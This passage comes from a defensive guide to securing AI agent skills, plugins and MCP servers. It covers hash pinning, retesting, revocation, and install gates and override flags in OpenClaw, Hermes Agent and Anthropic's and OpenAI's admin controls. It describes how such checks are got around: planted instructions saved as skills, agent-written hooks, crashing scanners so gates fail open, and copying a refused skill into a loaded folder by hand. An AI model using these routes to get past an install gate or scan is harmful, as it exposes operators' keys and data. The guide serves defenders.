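Noma describes five risky combinations. One is untrusted input, sensitive data and outside communication, which together let a planted instruction cause a leak. The other four involve malicious text inside trusted records, untrusted input to an agent that can run any code, destructive powers without human approval, and changes to an agent's memory that lead to repeated small payments. Noma found that half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also took untrusted input and had access to sensitive data, so a single server may have all three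 parts of the first combination. These are a vendor's findings about popular components, and they measure what the components could do, not how often they cause harm.

### Pinning what the operator tested

To pin a component by hash, the operator records the hash of the tested files and sets the installer to reject anything else. Under Metere's scheme, a TESTED label likewise applies to only one hash, so any edit cancels it. Pinning by version number is weaker because a publisher may be able to replace the files without changing the number. The operator also needs to pin the dependencies, usually with a lockfile that lists the exact version and hash of each one. The ClawHub registry's scan of *OpenClaw Update Runbook*, a skill for maintaining OpenClaw, flags commands that install plugins from `@latest` and recommends known-good versions for production machines.

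A remote server has no files to hash. Kraishan suggests recording its host at first use and alerting the user if it changes. The client can also record the tool definitions, but then it has to decide which changes justify asking the user again. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when an update widens what the agent can request. Approval carries over if

*π*<sub>K</sub>[*S*′] ⊆ *π*<sub>K</sub>[*S*]

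where *S* is the old schema, *S*′ the new one, and *π*<sub>K</sub> picks out the values that sensitive inputs can take, including defaults and omissions. By default, the rule treats every input as sensitive, so a publisher cannot avoid it by choosing a harmless-sounding name.

They compared four rules on releases from January 2025 to September 2026:

| When the client asks again | Re-approvals for existing tools |
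|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to its input schema | 1,197 |
| Changes that may break old requests | 617 |
| Changes that widen an input, or that the checker cannot decide | 645 |

The third rule produces the fewest questions but accepts all 412 compatible widenings. The fourth catches them with 28 more questions, although Ameur and colleagues concede that 645 questions are still enough to encourage automatic approval. None of the four rules detects a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same definition.

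### Old versions and changes during a session

A signature remains valid after somebody finds a flaw in the files it covers. If version 8 of a skill fixes a flaw, an attacker who controls the download can still offer the signed version 7. Metere's rule against older manifests prevents this, except on a newly installed machine that has not yet received version 8. The operator should give such a machine a minimum version. The rule also makes it harder to go back if version 8 is faulty, because the signer would have to reissue the version 7 files as version 9.

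The operator can also forbid changes while the agent is working. In Metere's design, skills stay fixed for the whole session. If the agent tries to edit one, the runtime treats the edit as an irreversible action, requires approval and logs the hashes before and after. An approved edit creates a new skill that needs verification before the next session.

MCP servers need a similar rule because they may announce new tool definitions mid-session. Ameur and colleagues built a proxy, a program between the client and the server, that hides a changed tool and blocks calls to it until the user approves the change. The proxy added about half a millisecond per call. Deciding whether a change widened an input usually took 22 milliseconds, but the slowest took 10.5 seconds.

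### Retesting

Each change in the first table can trigger a retest of the evidence in the table's last column. Remote servers and web content also need tests at fixed intervals, since they can change without any event on the operator's machine. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that turn malicious through many small changes. An operator should therefore compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, not just the previous one.

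Chen and colleagues propose a cheap retest for tools:

1. At admission, send the tool many valid requests and store the responses, leaving out details such as timestamps that always vary.
2. Later, choose some of those requests at random and in secret, and send them again.
3. Refuse the tool if the responses differ too much from the stored ones.

If a share *q* of the stored requests would reveal a change, a random sample of *m* requests misses it with a probability of roughly

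(1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *q* = 5 percent, a sample of 32 requests misses the change about 19 percent of the time, and a sample of 64 misses it about 4 percent of the time. In tests on eight altered tools whose changes the stored requests could reveal, an exact comparison on 32 requests wrongly accepted the altered tool in 0.6 percent of checks. It always accepted two other altered tools, because none of the stored requests produced a different response. The method also misses a tool that gives the right answer but secretly copies the data elsewhere. The operator needs a test account for a tool that sends email or makes payments, because the requests have real effects.

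Retests also find unchanged skills that no longer work because a web address, software version or login method has changed. In one set of tests, the checker in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) found every changed address and version, but only 60 to 67 percent of changes to configurations and data formats.

### Revoking a signer or a version

An operator who learns that a component is harmful needs to refuse new installations, find the installed copies, stop the agents that have loaded them and replace any passwords or keys the component could read. Waiting for the registry to act is risky. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their report, 8 of the 76 malicious skills they had confirmed were still available on ClawHub.

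The operator can block one version by its hash or remove its signer from the accepted list. Blocking a version suits a case like TanStack's, where earlier releases were still sound. Removing the signer is better if the attacker still has the key or the publisher is dishonest, but it also disables the publisher's good components. For less certain cases, *SoK* suggests moving a skill that behaves oddly to a lower level of trust.

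Metere lists revocation during a session as an open problem. He wants the runtime to remove a revoked signer's skills at the next action it checks, but his design locks the list of signers at startup. Until somebody resolves this, the safe course is to stop the agent and restart it with the updated list.

### How OpenClaw pins plugins

OpenClaw's rules for plugins show how these remedies work in a product. Suppose an operator installs a calendar plugin from npm with the `--pin` option. According to OpenClaw's *Install plugins* and OpenClaw's *uninstall and update*:

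1. OpenClaw records the exact package name and version, along with npm's integrity hash.
2. It prepares the plugin and its dependencies in a separate folder and finishes its checks there. If a check fails, any version already installed stays in place.
3. At later updates it keeps the pinned version. If it finds a newer release, it reports it and prints the command for switching.
4. If a downloaded package does not match the stored hash, OpenClaw shows both hashes and asks the user whether to continue. An automatic update fails closed unless its caller has set another policy.

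The `--pin` option works only for plugins from npm. The operator instead requests a specific version of a ClawHub plugin, or a specific branch, tag or commit of a Git plugin. A commit is the safest choice for Git, because the repository's owner can move a branch or tag to different code.

Pins on OpenClaw's own plugins are less permanent. According to the September 2026 documentation, updates would keep exact pins, with narrow exceptions. Under a newer rule, later updates can return these plugins to automatic tracking if the recorded version is no newer than OpenClaw itself, even if the user pinned it deliberately. This helps users who never meant to pin a plugin, since older versions of OpenClaw sometimes recorded exact versions automatically. An operator who relies on a pin should check it after every update.

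These records cover a plugin's source and files, so checking the hash will not show an operator that the plugin needs retesting after they switch models, widen permissions or add another plugin.

### The cost of staying on an old version

A pinned component also misses security fixes. For example, OSV's *GHSA 3vvq q2qc 7rmp*, a security advisory, reports that OpenClaw versions up to 2026.4.1 could install ClawHub plugins without enforcing integrity checks. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this, but an operator who had pinned OpenClaw at 2026.4.1 would have kept the flaw.

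Pinning needs an update procedure and a person responsible for it. That person follows security advisories for each pinned component and its dependencies. When a new version appears, they compare it with the approved one, repeat the checks that the change affects, try it on one machine and then pin the new version. They keep the old files in case the update fails.

The hard decision is how long to wait before installing a new release. Waiting a few days to install a routine release gives other people time to discover an attack like the one on TanStack, but the same delay leaves the operator exposed if the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. If the operator cannot finish the checks quickly, they can disable the component until the checks are done.

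## Deciding whether to refuse, restrict or install

Evidence about a component has no effect until somebody writes a rule for acting on it. A gate applies that rule at installation, using facts such as the component's source and scan result to return one of a few outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allow | The component installs with no message |
| Warn | The user sees a message, and the installation goes ahead |
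| Ask | The installation waits until an authorised person answers |
| Quarantine | The files go to a place the agent cannot load them from, while a scan runs or a person decides |
| Restrict | The component installs with less access than it would normally have |
| Block | The component does not install |

The difference between warning and asking matters most when an installation runs unattended, because the installation continues after a warning but stops at a question that nobody answers.

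Products use these words inconsistently. OpenClaw's install policy has a "warn" result that stops the installation until somebody acknowledges it, so it works as an "ask". The "Review" result from OpenClaw's registry is only a warning, because the installation continues. In Anthropic's scanner, a "warn" result falls between the two: the skill remains usable, but behind a banner that the user has to acknowledge. An operator should test each result on a harmless component before relying on its name.

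### Rules based on the source

The gate can permit only the sources or components on an allowlist, or permit everything except those on a blocklist. Blocklists work badly on open registries, because an attacker can return under a new account. The people maintaining an allowlist don't have to anticipate attackers, but they have to deal with a request every time a useful component is missing.

In many products, the allowlist names whole marketplaces instead of individual components. An operator who adds ClawHub to such a list approves every skill there, including those that strangers upload later. Approving a whole marketplace makes more sense when somebody reviews every entry.

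A private registry can be that marketplace. The organisation copies approved components into it, and staff install only from there. The copies stay the same when the originals change or disappear. Somebody still has to review each component before copying it and bring in security fixes later.

A scan gives evidence about what is in a particular component, but the risk that remains after a clean scan depends on how common malicious components are at the source. The same clean scan left a 0.02 percent chance that a component was malicious on the safer registries and a 1.8 percent chance on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign. A rule that uses both the scan result and the source should therefore make better decisions than a rule that uses only one.

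### Hermes Agent's table

Hermes Agent, an agent program from Nous Research, has a rule of this kind. When a user installs a skill, Hermes downloads it into quarantine, scans it for suspicious patterns and looks up the result in a table. MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026) quotes the table from the program's source code:

| Where the skill came from | Safe | Caution | Dangerous |
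|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Community | Allow | Block | Block |
| Written by the agent | Allow | Allow | Ask |

The current documentation, Nous Research's *Skills System*, is consistent with the first three rows. It gives the skill repositories of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA as examples of trusted sources. Optional skills in Nous Research's own repository count as built-in. Nearly everything else, including ClawHub and any web address, counts as community.

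If the scanner rates a skill "caution", Hermes installs it when it came from Anthropic's repository. Hermes blocks identical files from a stranger's repository, although a user can force that installation. A "dangerous" rating blocks the skill in both cases.

The weakest cell is the one that allows a community skill with a "safe" rating, because a clean pattern scan is poor evidence of safety. The PDF skill that secretly uploads tax forms might well get this rating because, according to MolTrust, the patterns match things like scripts that send out keys, read stored credentials or destroy files. The cell for trusted sources with a "caution" rating is also a risk. An attacker who took over one of the four repositories, as happened with TanStack's releases, would only need to avoid a "dangerous" rating.

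MolTrust's main objection is that the table ignores a publisher's identity and record. It treats a publisher with a year of useful, harmless skills the same as a five-minute-old account. MolTrust proposes an extra level for publishers with a verified identity, and discloses that it sells a product for verifying one. It concedes that a verified publisher can still be dangerous, and gives the example of xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, where the person who added a backdoor had first done legitimate work on the project for about three years. But it argues that verifying identity makes attacks harder to repeat and helps investigators warn everyone who installed a bad skill.

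That argument is reasonable, but a short fixed list also lets an operator see in seconds whom they are trusting. A more practical problem is that a company wanting its own internal repository to count as trusted has to get the change into Hermes's code.

#### Skills that take another route

The last row of the table has little effect by default. MolTrust found that the scan for agent-written skills was off unless the operator enabled it. By default, Nous Research also lets agents write skills without approval. An agent that read a planted instruction could therefore save it as a skill without a scan or review. Operators can turn on an approval setting that holds every change until someone has seen it.

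A software project may also carry its own skills, which developers download with the code. Hermes ignores these until the user declares the project trusted. It then scans each skill, and scans it again whenever its content changes. It blocks only skills rated "dangerous", so trusting a project has much the same effect as moving its skills to the "trusted" row. A project's skills also override others with the same name, so a project skill named `deploy` would replace the company's own `deploy` skill while the agent works in that project.

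One kind of add-on, the event hook, runs without any check. Hermes's messaging service loads these small programs from a particular folder whenever it starts. Nous Research's *Security* defends this on the grounds that anyone who can write to that folder can already run code by editing the settings. This is true of people, but the agent can normally write to the folder too. If a skill caused the agent to save a program there, the program would run with the service's privileges after the next restart. An operator can prevent this by setting file permissions that make the folder read-only for the agent.

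### OpenClaw's order of checks

OpenClaw applies several checks in sequence instead of one table. Suppose a user installs a calendar plugin that a stranger has published on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw:

1. Before downloading anything, OpenClaw looks up the release's trust record on ClawHub and prints the outcome with a summary of the audit. It refuses the plugin if ClawHub has disabled the download or returned a blocking outcome. If the outcome is "Review", the installation continues.
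2. OpenClaw downloads the plugin and verifies the files against their recorded hashes.
3. If the operator has written an install policy, OpenClaw runs it on the downloaded files. The policy returns allow, warn or block.
4. The user reviews and accepts the capabilities the plugin asks for.
5. OpenClaw puts the plugin in place.

A plugin from npm, a Git repository or a local archive has no ClawHub record, so OpenClaw warns the user about the source and asks them to confirm it.

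#### The "Review" result

Restricting a component is a useful middle option because the evidence often conflicts. For example, *Agent Guardrails* is a skill on ClawHub that adds safety checks to a software project. The audit on its page contains a critical finding because the skill runs shell commands, but all 66 VirusTotal scanners rated it clean. According to the written summary, the skill appears to do what it claims but permanently changes how Git and the agent behave, so people should read its scripts first.

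This advice is useful if the user reads it before installing. But after a "Review" result, OpenClaw prints the audit and continues without pausing, so the user may read it only after the plugin is installed, if at all. An operator who wants a pause needs an install policy that returns "warn" or "block" for those plugins.

#### The exemptions for official plugins

Official plugins skip the first check when a user installs them directly from ClawHub. Plugins that ship with OpenClaw, and verified ones from its own catalogue, also skip the request for capabilities. This is somewhat reasonable, because anyone who runs OpenClaw already trusts its developers. The exemption depends on the verified source, not the name, so a local copy labelled as an official plugin still needs the user's consent.

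Skipping the trust record is harder to justify. If someone took over an official package, that record would be an obvious place for ClawHub to post a warning, but a direct installation would not check it. OpenClaw already has a stricter procedure for plugins installed as part of a "Claw", which can install several at once. That procedure checks the trust record even for official packages and requires a separate acknowledgement of a "Review" result. Operators would be safer if direct installations worked the same way.

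### When the scan itself fails

Scans sometimes do not finish, for example because a server is down or a strange file crashes the scanner. The gate then has to fail open, letting the installation proceed, or fail closed, blocking it.

Before version 2026.3.31, a failed security scan did not stop OpenClaw from installing a plugin, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-41377 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. An attacker could benefit if the operator went ahead despite a visible warning. VulnCheck, the security company that reported the flaw to the database, rated it 5.1 out of 10, or medium, taking into account that a user has to act for an attack to work.

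The flaw matters because it gives attackers a second way past the scanner. They can hide the malicious part, or they can make the scan crash. If a scanner has recall *r* and fails on a share *e* of malicious components, a gate that fails open catches only

*r*(1 − *e*)

of them. With a recall of 87 percent and random failures on 10 percent of components, the gate catches about 78 percent. But an attacker who finds a file that always crashes the scanner raises *e* to 1 for their own components, and the gate then catches none of them.

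Failing closed has a cost too, because the gate also blocks harmless components whenever a scan fails. If *f* is the scanner's false-positive rate and *e* is now the share of harmless components on which it fails, the gate stops

*f* + (1 − *f*)*e*

of harmless components. For a false-positive rate of 2 percent and a failure rate of 1 percent, that is about 3 percent. This is usually a small price, since most installations can wait an hour. It is higher for an urgent security fix, which is why an operator needs some way of disabling the old version in the meantime.

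Anthropic's scanner fails closed. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, nobody can use a skill until its scan is complete. OpenClaw's install policy now also fails closed, and no command-line option overrides a policy that fails to run.

Hermes can run a second scanner, made by NVIDIA, that looks for hidden characters, leaked personal data and faulty scripts. If the scanner is not installed, Hermes skips it without notifying the user. The second scan is only advisory, so skipping it doesn't let in anything that Hermes would otherwise have blocked. But an operator may believe that two scanners have checked a skill when only one has.

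### What the large platforms offer organisations

#### Anthropic

Anthropic lets customers on its Team and Enterprise plans create private marketplaces. Each plugin can be required, installed by default, available for people to install themselves, or unavailable, according to Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization*.

The first two settings deserve caution because they also install the plugin in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the plugin's MCP servers and other programs run on each employee's computer. An administrator who makes a malicious plugin mandatory therefore puts it on many machines at once, and employees cannot turn it off.

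Enterprise customers can choose different settings for different groups of staff. If someone belongs to two groups, the more permissive setting applies, so they may receive a plugin that one of their groups is not supposed to have. Anthropic says it did not design groups as a security boundary. To keep a plugin away from most people, an administrator should make it unavailable to the whole organisation and then grant it to the groups that need it.

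Owners can also set an allowlist and a blocklist of marketplaces, and a marketplace on both lists is blocked. In the Claude apps, the lists don't remove marketplaces that people added earlier or cover plugin files that people upload directly. Claude Code is stricter, according to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a summary of the settings by the security vendor PromptArmor. It checks the lists again at every installation and update, so a marketplace added before the policy cannot supply new plugins. PromptArmor also notes that an empty allowlist blocks every marketplace, whereas leaving the setting out permits them all. An administrator who deletes the setting would therefore remove the protection without seeing an error.

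In August, Anthropic also began to scan skills and plugins for malicious content, though only for Enterprise customers. Claude reads each new upload or edit and returns pass, warn or fail, usually within two minutes. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* lists several exclusions:

- skills and plugins that were in the organisation before it turned scanning on
- skills that users create with Claude
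- MCP servers, and skills that arrive through them
- organisations with certain privacy arrangements, such as those for health data

Anthropic adds that the scan does not cover skills that developers upload through its programming interface.

Anthropic stores the results, so uploading the same files again returns the same answer. This helps because a model may otherwise reject a skill one day and accept it the next, but a small edit still triggers a new scan. The help page gives no recall or false-positive rate, so a customer cannot calculate how much a pass reduces the risk. It warns that a pass is not a guarantee and that the scan will not catch a skill that misbehaves by accident.

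Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises Anthropic for selling add-ons to small teams while reserving the malware check for large customers. Enterprise plans have a minimum of 20 seats, so a company of ten people would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has people. Novaknown also reports that Team plans have no audit logs, which makes it hard to find out afterwards which skill ran.

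The criticism about scanning is fair, since small companies probably need scanning more because they are less likely to employ anyone who can review code. But Team customers can also use the marketplace lists and the "unavailable" setting, so Novaknown is wrong to claim that they can enforce only a ban on user-created skills. Novaknown itself recommends an allowlist later in the article.

#### OpenAI

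OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* mainly covers what a plugin can do once installed. An OpenAI plugin may contain skills as well as "apps", which connect ChatGPT to outside services such as email. Administrators control the plugin and its apps separately, so an employee may have the plugin but not be able to use its apps.

For many apps, the administrator can allow reading but not writing. A separate permission determines when ChatGPT has to ask the user. Under the strictest option, ChatGPT asks before every action. The next option lets it read without asking, and a third also lets it make changes classed as low-risk. An administrator could let an email app read messages but not send them, which amounts to a restricted installation.

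Another setting controls what happens when an app gains new actions. The administrator can enable them all, enable only those that read, or disable them. The last two options prevent an update from quietly adding the power to delete files. They might not catch a change like the one in Desktop Commander, which added an input to an existing action.

OpenAI generally keeps new plugins and apps disabled for Enterprise and education customers until an administrator has reviewed them, but it enables apps by default on the Business plan. The controls are weaker for plugins that contain only skills. Once an administrator enables one for the workspace, other eligible members can use it even if their role is marked as disabled. This is a serious gap, because a skill can do harm through its instructions alone. Administrators can, however, decide which roles may upload, share and install workspace skills.

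#### GitHub and Microsoft

In June, GitHub (2026) added an allowlist of plugin marketplaces, in public preview for its Copilot command-line tool and Microsoft's VS Code. The setting applies to everyone licensed through a company's Copilot Business or Enterprise account. GitHub claims that it removes the risk of users installing untrusted plugins, but this is true only if everything in the approved marketplaces is trustworthy. GitHub's own command for installing skills comes with a warning that they may contain malicious scripts.

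Microsoft scans every extension in the VS Code marketplace for malware at no charge, according to Novaknown. It also signs extensions and uninstalls them from users' machines after blocking them. Automatic removal is valuable because it deals with copies already installed. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because most editor extensions are ordinary code, and a malware scanner can miss an attack written in plain English.

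### What the vendors tell reviewers to check

Anthropic's guide for organisations that review skills themselves rates five features as a high concern: scripts, instructions that try to manipulate Claude, references to MCP tools, network access, and passwords or keys written into the files. Access to files outside the skill's folder and instructions to use tools are a medium concern.

The guide then lists eight steps for the reviewer, including reading every file, running the scripts in a sandbox, listing every command the skill instructs Claude to run, and checking that web addresses lead where they should. It also recommends considering what a skill could do by combining file access with network access. A skill's author should not review it, even when the author is a colleague.

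These steps would probably catch the uploading PDF skill, but the guide does not explain how to turn its ratings into a decision. It rates any skill with a script as a high concern, and refusing all of them would rule out Anthropic's own PDF skill. Operators have to add their own decision rule. For example, they could require a container for every skill with a script, and a second reviewer if the skill also uses the network.

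Anthropic also asks authors to supply three to five sample requests for each skill and to test it on every model the organisation uses. Those tests are enough to show whether a skill is useful, but far too few to show that it is safe.

OpenAI advises developers to treat skills as privileged code and not to trust them until somebody has checked them. It also warns against products that let consumers pick any skill from an open catalogue, as ClawHub's users do.

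### Installing with restrictions

Only restriction reduces the damage from an attack that every check has missed. In a container with no network access, for example, the PDF skill could still fill in forms, but the upload would fail.

Hermes containers receive none of the user's stored keys by default, and they limit memory, disk space and the number of running programs. Local MCP servers receive only a few harmless settings, such as the user's name and language, plus any keys the operator has deliberately assigned to them. They therefore don't inherit every key in the agent's environment, but a server that runs under the user's account could still open a file where keys are stored. The operator still needs a container or a separate account to prevent this.

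Some of Hermes's conveniences weaken the restriction. When a skill is loaded, Hermes automatically passes any available key listed as required in the skill's file into the container, so the skill's publisher chooses which keys to request. Hermes blocks requests for its own most sensitive credentials, but a skill could still request the key to the company's code repository. Hermes also stops asking for approval of dangerous commands inside a container, on the grounds that they cannot harm the host machine. That reasoning holds for commands that delete files, but a program in the container could still send the key to a stranger, so an operator should also limit the container's network access.

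If a skill has to send email or make payments, the operator can give it a separate account with a low spending limit, or let it write drafts that a person sends. According to Novaknown, Claude Code has a setting that stops skills from running shell commands. This setting would disable many useful skills, but it suits staff who only need written instructions.

Every restriction takes time to set up and removes some function. People who have to approve too many actions may stop reading the requests, so an automatic limit is usually better than one that requires approval.

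### Comparing the expected losses

An operator can compare these choices by multiplying the chance that a component is malicious by the damage it would do. Suppose that a malicious component would cost the organisation $500,000, and that the component in question has passed the test described under "Running a component under observation". The unrounded chances that it is malicious anyway give these expected losses, first for the safer registries and then for ClawHub during ClawHavoc:

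0.0002125 × $500,000 ≈ $106

0.01777 × $500,000 ≈ $8,900

Restriction changes the damage and not the probability. If the operator withholds passwords and keys, so that a malicious component could do only $20,000 of damage, the second figure becomes

0.01777 × $20,000 ≈ $355

The operator then has to weigh these losses against the benefit. Suppose the component saves ten hours of work a year at $60 an hour, or $600, and that restricting it costs two of those hours, or $120. The expected result after one year is:

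| | Safer registries | ClawHub during ClawHavoc |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Restrict | $476 | $125 |
| Install normally | $494 | −$8,284 |

On the safer registries, installing with restrictions and installing normally are almost equally good, so the choice may depend on how inconvenient the restrictions are. On ClawHub, installing normally is much worse than refusing, but installing with restrictions is still slightly better than refusing.

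More generally, let *p* be the chance that the component is malicious, *L* the loss with normal access and *L*′ the loss with restricted access. Restriction is worth it if it costs less than

*p*(*L* − *L*′)

That is about $102 for the safer registries and about $8,500 for ClawHub. An operator can therefore justify a lot of inconvenience for a component from a dangerous source, but only an hour or two of work for one from a safer source.

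#### If staff ignore a refusal

The table values a refusal at zero, which assumes that people obey it. An employee who needs the component may install it privately, with full access and without telling anyone. If this happens after a share *s* of refusals, the expected loss from refusing is *spL*. It is higher than the expected loss from a restricted installation, *pL*′, whenever

*s* > *L*′/*L*

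With these figures, that is $20,000/$500,000, or 4 percent. The probability *p* cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how likely the component is to be malicious. If more than one refusal in 25 leads to a private installation, the organisation would lose less on average by offering a restricted version.

This assumes that a private installation exposes the same passwords and data as an official one, but an employee who uses a personal laptop may expose less. Employers also cannot easily measure *s*, because people hide what they are not supposed to do. Still, 4 percent is low enough that an operator should try to offer an alternative with each refusal, such as an approved component that does the same job.

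#### What the arithmetic leaves out

The probabilities are uncertain. For the reasons given earlier, the test's recall could be 77 percent instead of 87. The expected loss for a normal installation from ClawHub would then rise from $8,900 to about $15,500. The probability for the safer registries is based on a count that misses some attacks, so the expected loss of $106 is probably too low.

The loss is uncertain too, and $500,000 may be too high for many attacks. A company that keeps no browser passwords or cryptocurrency wallets on the agent's machine would lose less to malware like ClawHavoc's.

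Risks also add up across components. If an operator installs 20 components from the dangerous registry and all of them have passed the test, the chance that at least one is malicious is

1 − (1 − 0.01777)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 30 percent

With 20 components from the safer registries, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 0.4 percent. All 20 may have access to the same passwords, so a single malicious one could cause the full loss.

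The expected loss of $8,900 reflects a small chance of losing $500,000, which would bankrupt a company with $300,000 in the bank. Such a company should pay more for restrictions than the expected loss alone would justify. The calculation also includes only the operator's losses, but customers may be harmed if their tax forms are stolen.

Finally, *p* covers only malicious components. Restrictions also reduce losses from honest mistakes, such as the flaw in clawnads, so leaving out those losses makes a normal installation look better than it is.

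## Overriding a refusal

A gate that applies any of these rules will sometimes refuse a component that someone has good reason to want. People use "override" to mean installing the component anyway, but also to mean several other decisions, and a gate should handle each differently.

### Five decisions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a gate refuses a plugin because it starts other programs on the user's machine. A person who overrides the refusal accepts that the plugin does this and could start harmful programs, but judges that the benefit is worth the risk.

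Correcting a false alarm means showing that the finding is wrong, so there is no risk to accept. For example, a scanner might refuse a skill because its documentation warns against running a destructive command. The remedy is to fix the scanner's rule, which also helps the next person who wants the skill.

A standing exception changes the rule for a whole class of components, including ones not yet written. The first row of Hermes's table is an example, because it allows every built-in skill regardless of the scan results.

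After installation, people approve actions one at a time, when the agent asks to run a particular command or send a particular email. Hermes waits 300 seconds for an answer by default, according to Nous Research, and blocks dangerous commands in scheduled jobs, where there may be nobody to answer.

Emergency access lets someone skip a check because waiting would do more harm. The refusal may be correct, or the gate may have no result because its scanner is down. Either way, somebody has to do the skipped check afterwards.

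An operator can use these cases to test whether a gate keeps the five apart:

| Decision | Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A manager accepts the risk of version 1.2 of the plugin | Version 1.2 installs, and the gate still refuses version 1.3 and other plugins with the same finding |
| Correcting a false alarm | The scanner's maintainer fixes the rule that matched the warning | The skill passes a new scan, and a skill that really runs the command still fails |
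| Standing exception | The operator exempts the company's own repository from a rule | A new plugin from that repository installs, and a stranger's copy of it does not |
| Approving a single action | A user lets the agent send one email | The agent has to ask again before it sends another |
| Emergency access | The scanner is down, and an administrator installs an urgent security fix | The access ends on time, and the gate scans the fix once the scanner works |

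If people override a false alarm instead of correcting it, everyone else gets the same refusal and becomes used to overriding it. If they grant a standing exception when they only needed to allow one plugin, they also accept the risk of components they have never seen.

### OpenClaw's flag in spring 2026

In spring 2026, OpenClaw scanned each plugin for dangerous code and refused to install it if the scan returned critical findings. A user could add the flag `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` to install it anyway. OpenClaw called this a "break-glass" option for false positives. That description mixes two of the five decisions, because "breaking the glass" normally means emergency access.

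The flag did not override a block caused by the operator's own policy or by a failed scan. A failed scan produces no findings, so the user would not know what risk they were accepting. CVE-2026-41377, a flaw that let plugins install after a failed scan, shows why this limit matters. The flag also affected only the user's own machine and could not make a release public again after ClawHub had blocked it.

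Its main weakness was that nothing tied it to a particular finding. A user could include it in their first attempt, before the scanner had reported anything. A malicious publisher could also put it in the installation command on the plugin's page, and many people would paste the whole line, as ClawHavoc's victims did with much stranger commands.

Long, a developer, describes the opposite problem in *Security Gates With No Keys*. OpenClaw blocked the installation of `openclaw-codex-app-server` because the plugin starts command-line programming agents, which is its purpose, and Long reports that the flag did not help. This contradicts OpenClaw's description of the flag, so Long may have encountered a bug or used a different version. The plugin does not seem obscure, because OpenClaw's own documentation uses it as an example of a package to install.

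### OpenClaw's design in October 2026

By October, the old flag no longer got a plugin past any check. OpenClaw still accepts the flag, so including it will not make old scripts fail.

The operator's install policy now produces the warnings. According to OpenClaw, a user in a terminal goes through these steps:

1. The policy examines the downloaded files and returns "warn".
2. OpenClaw prints the reason and the findings. If this text is longer than 4,000 characters, OpenClaw stops without offering a choice, and somebody has to shorten the policy's output first.
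3. The user types the plugin's name to install it anyway.
4. OpenClaw runs the policy on the files again. If the policy now returns "block" or fails to run, the installation stops.

The second evaluation protects the user if the files or the policy changed while they were reading. Without the length limit, a publisher could bury one serious finding under hundreds of trivial ones. Typing a name takes slightly more thought than pressing "y" and makes it harder to approve the wrong plugin.

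These protections are weaker outside the terminal. In OpenClaw's graphical interface, the user clicks a button labelled "Install anyway", and a program that calls OpenClaw directly can acknowledge the warning by setting one field to `true`.

OpenClaw has also divided consent among three flags:

| Flag | What it approves | What it leaves in force |
|---|---|---|
| `--force` | A source other than ClawHub, and replacing an existing plugin | The install policy and the request for capabilities |
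| `--accept-capabilities` | The capabilities the plugin requests | The install policy |
| `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning` | Every policy warning in that command | Policy blocks and policy failures |

This is a clear improvement, because a user who trusts a Git repository has not thereby agreed to let its plugin read their files.

The last flag is still too broad. Suppose an administrator reviews and accepts a warning that a calendar plugin starts other programs, then adds the flag to a setup script that doesn't specify a version. A week later, the script downloads a newer release, and the policy warns that the plugin starts other programs and reads stored passwords. The flag approves both warnings, although nobody has seen the one about passwords. OpenClaw runs the policy again, but that only helps if the policy now blocks the plugin. The script would be safer if it specified an exact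 version, and safer still if the flag required the hash of the files and the identifier of each accepted warning.

The change may also have removed a check. OpenClaw's spring description of installing from Git included a scan for dangerous code, but the October version lists the operator's install policy instead. If the built-in scan is gone, plugins from npm or Git get no local scan unless the operator has written a policy. Long's plugin would then install after the other prompts, and a malicious plugin might too.

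### Hermes Agent's force option

Hermes Agent's `--force` option for installing skills does not currently override a "dangerous" verdict, although accounts conflict on this. Nous Research states in its documentation that the option overrides a "caution" verdict but not a "dangerous" one. Code from July 2026 in *Skills Guard* enforces this for community and trusted sources.

The conflicting accounts probably come from changes earlier in the year. Nous Research's March 12 release notes, *Hermes Agent v0.2.0 (v2026.3.12)* (2026), report that `--force` could no longer override a "dangerous" verdict. In issue 1006 in the project's repository, *Skills Guard*, teknium1 then asked for the reverse. teknium1 pointed out that the program refused every dangerous skill before it consulted the table of sources, so the row that allows built-in skills had no effect on those verdicts. For example, the program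 refused an official email skill because the skill's text mentioned Hermes's settings file and a command for installing a Python package.

The issue proposed consulting the table first and letting `--force` override everything. The first change was a good fix because it applied an exception the developers had already chosen. The second would have let any user install a stranger's skill even if it had received the worst possible verdict, and fixing the problem with official skills did not require it. The project appears to have adopted both changes for a time. By June 6, however, MolTrust described a group of sources for which `--force` could not override a "dangerous" verdict.

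Some of the confusion remains in Hermes's code comments and documentation. A comment at the top of the July code still describes community skills with findings as blocked "unless --force", although the code does not let `--force` override a "dangerous" verdict. The documentation demonstrates `--force` on Anthropic's PDF skill, where it should make no difference under the July code, because Hermes already allows a "caution" verdict from that source and `--force` cannot override a "dangerous" one. The documentation also lists `--force` among common commands, which may teach people to add it before they have seen a verdict.

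#### When one match is final

The July code rates a skill "dangerous" if it matches even one pattern of critical severity. One such pattern matches Python code that reads a key or password from the environment, which legitimate skills routinely do. Nous Research tells authors how to declare the keys their skills need, and its example is a key for the GIF service Tenor. A community skill that reads this key in the usual way in Python would be rated "dangerous", and its user could not override the verdict.

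Hermes loads skills from a folder on the user's machine and from any other folders the user lists in the settings. The documentation describes scans for skills from online sources and software projects, but does not mention one for files that a user copies by hand. Someone who downloads the Tenor skill and copies it into one of these folders may therefore get around the refusal, avoiding both the scan and the log of blocked installations.

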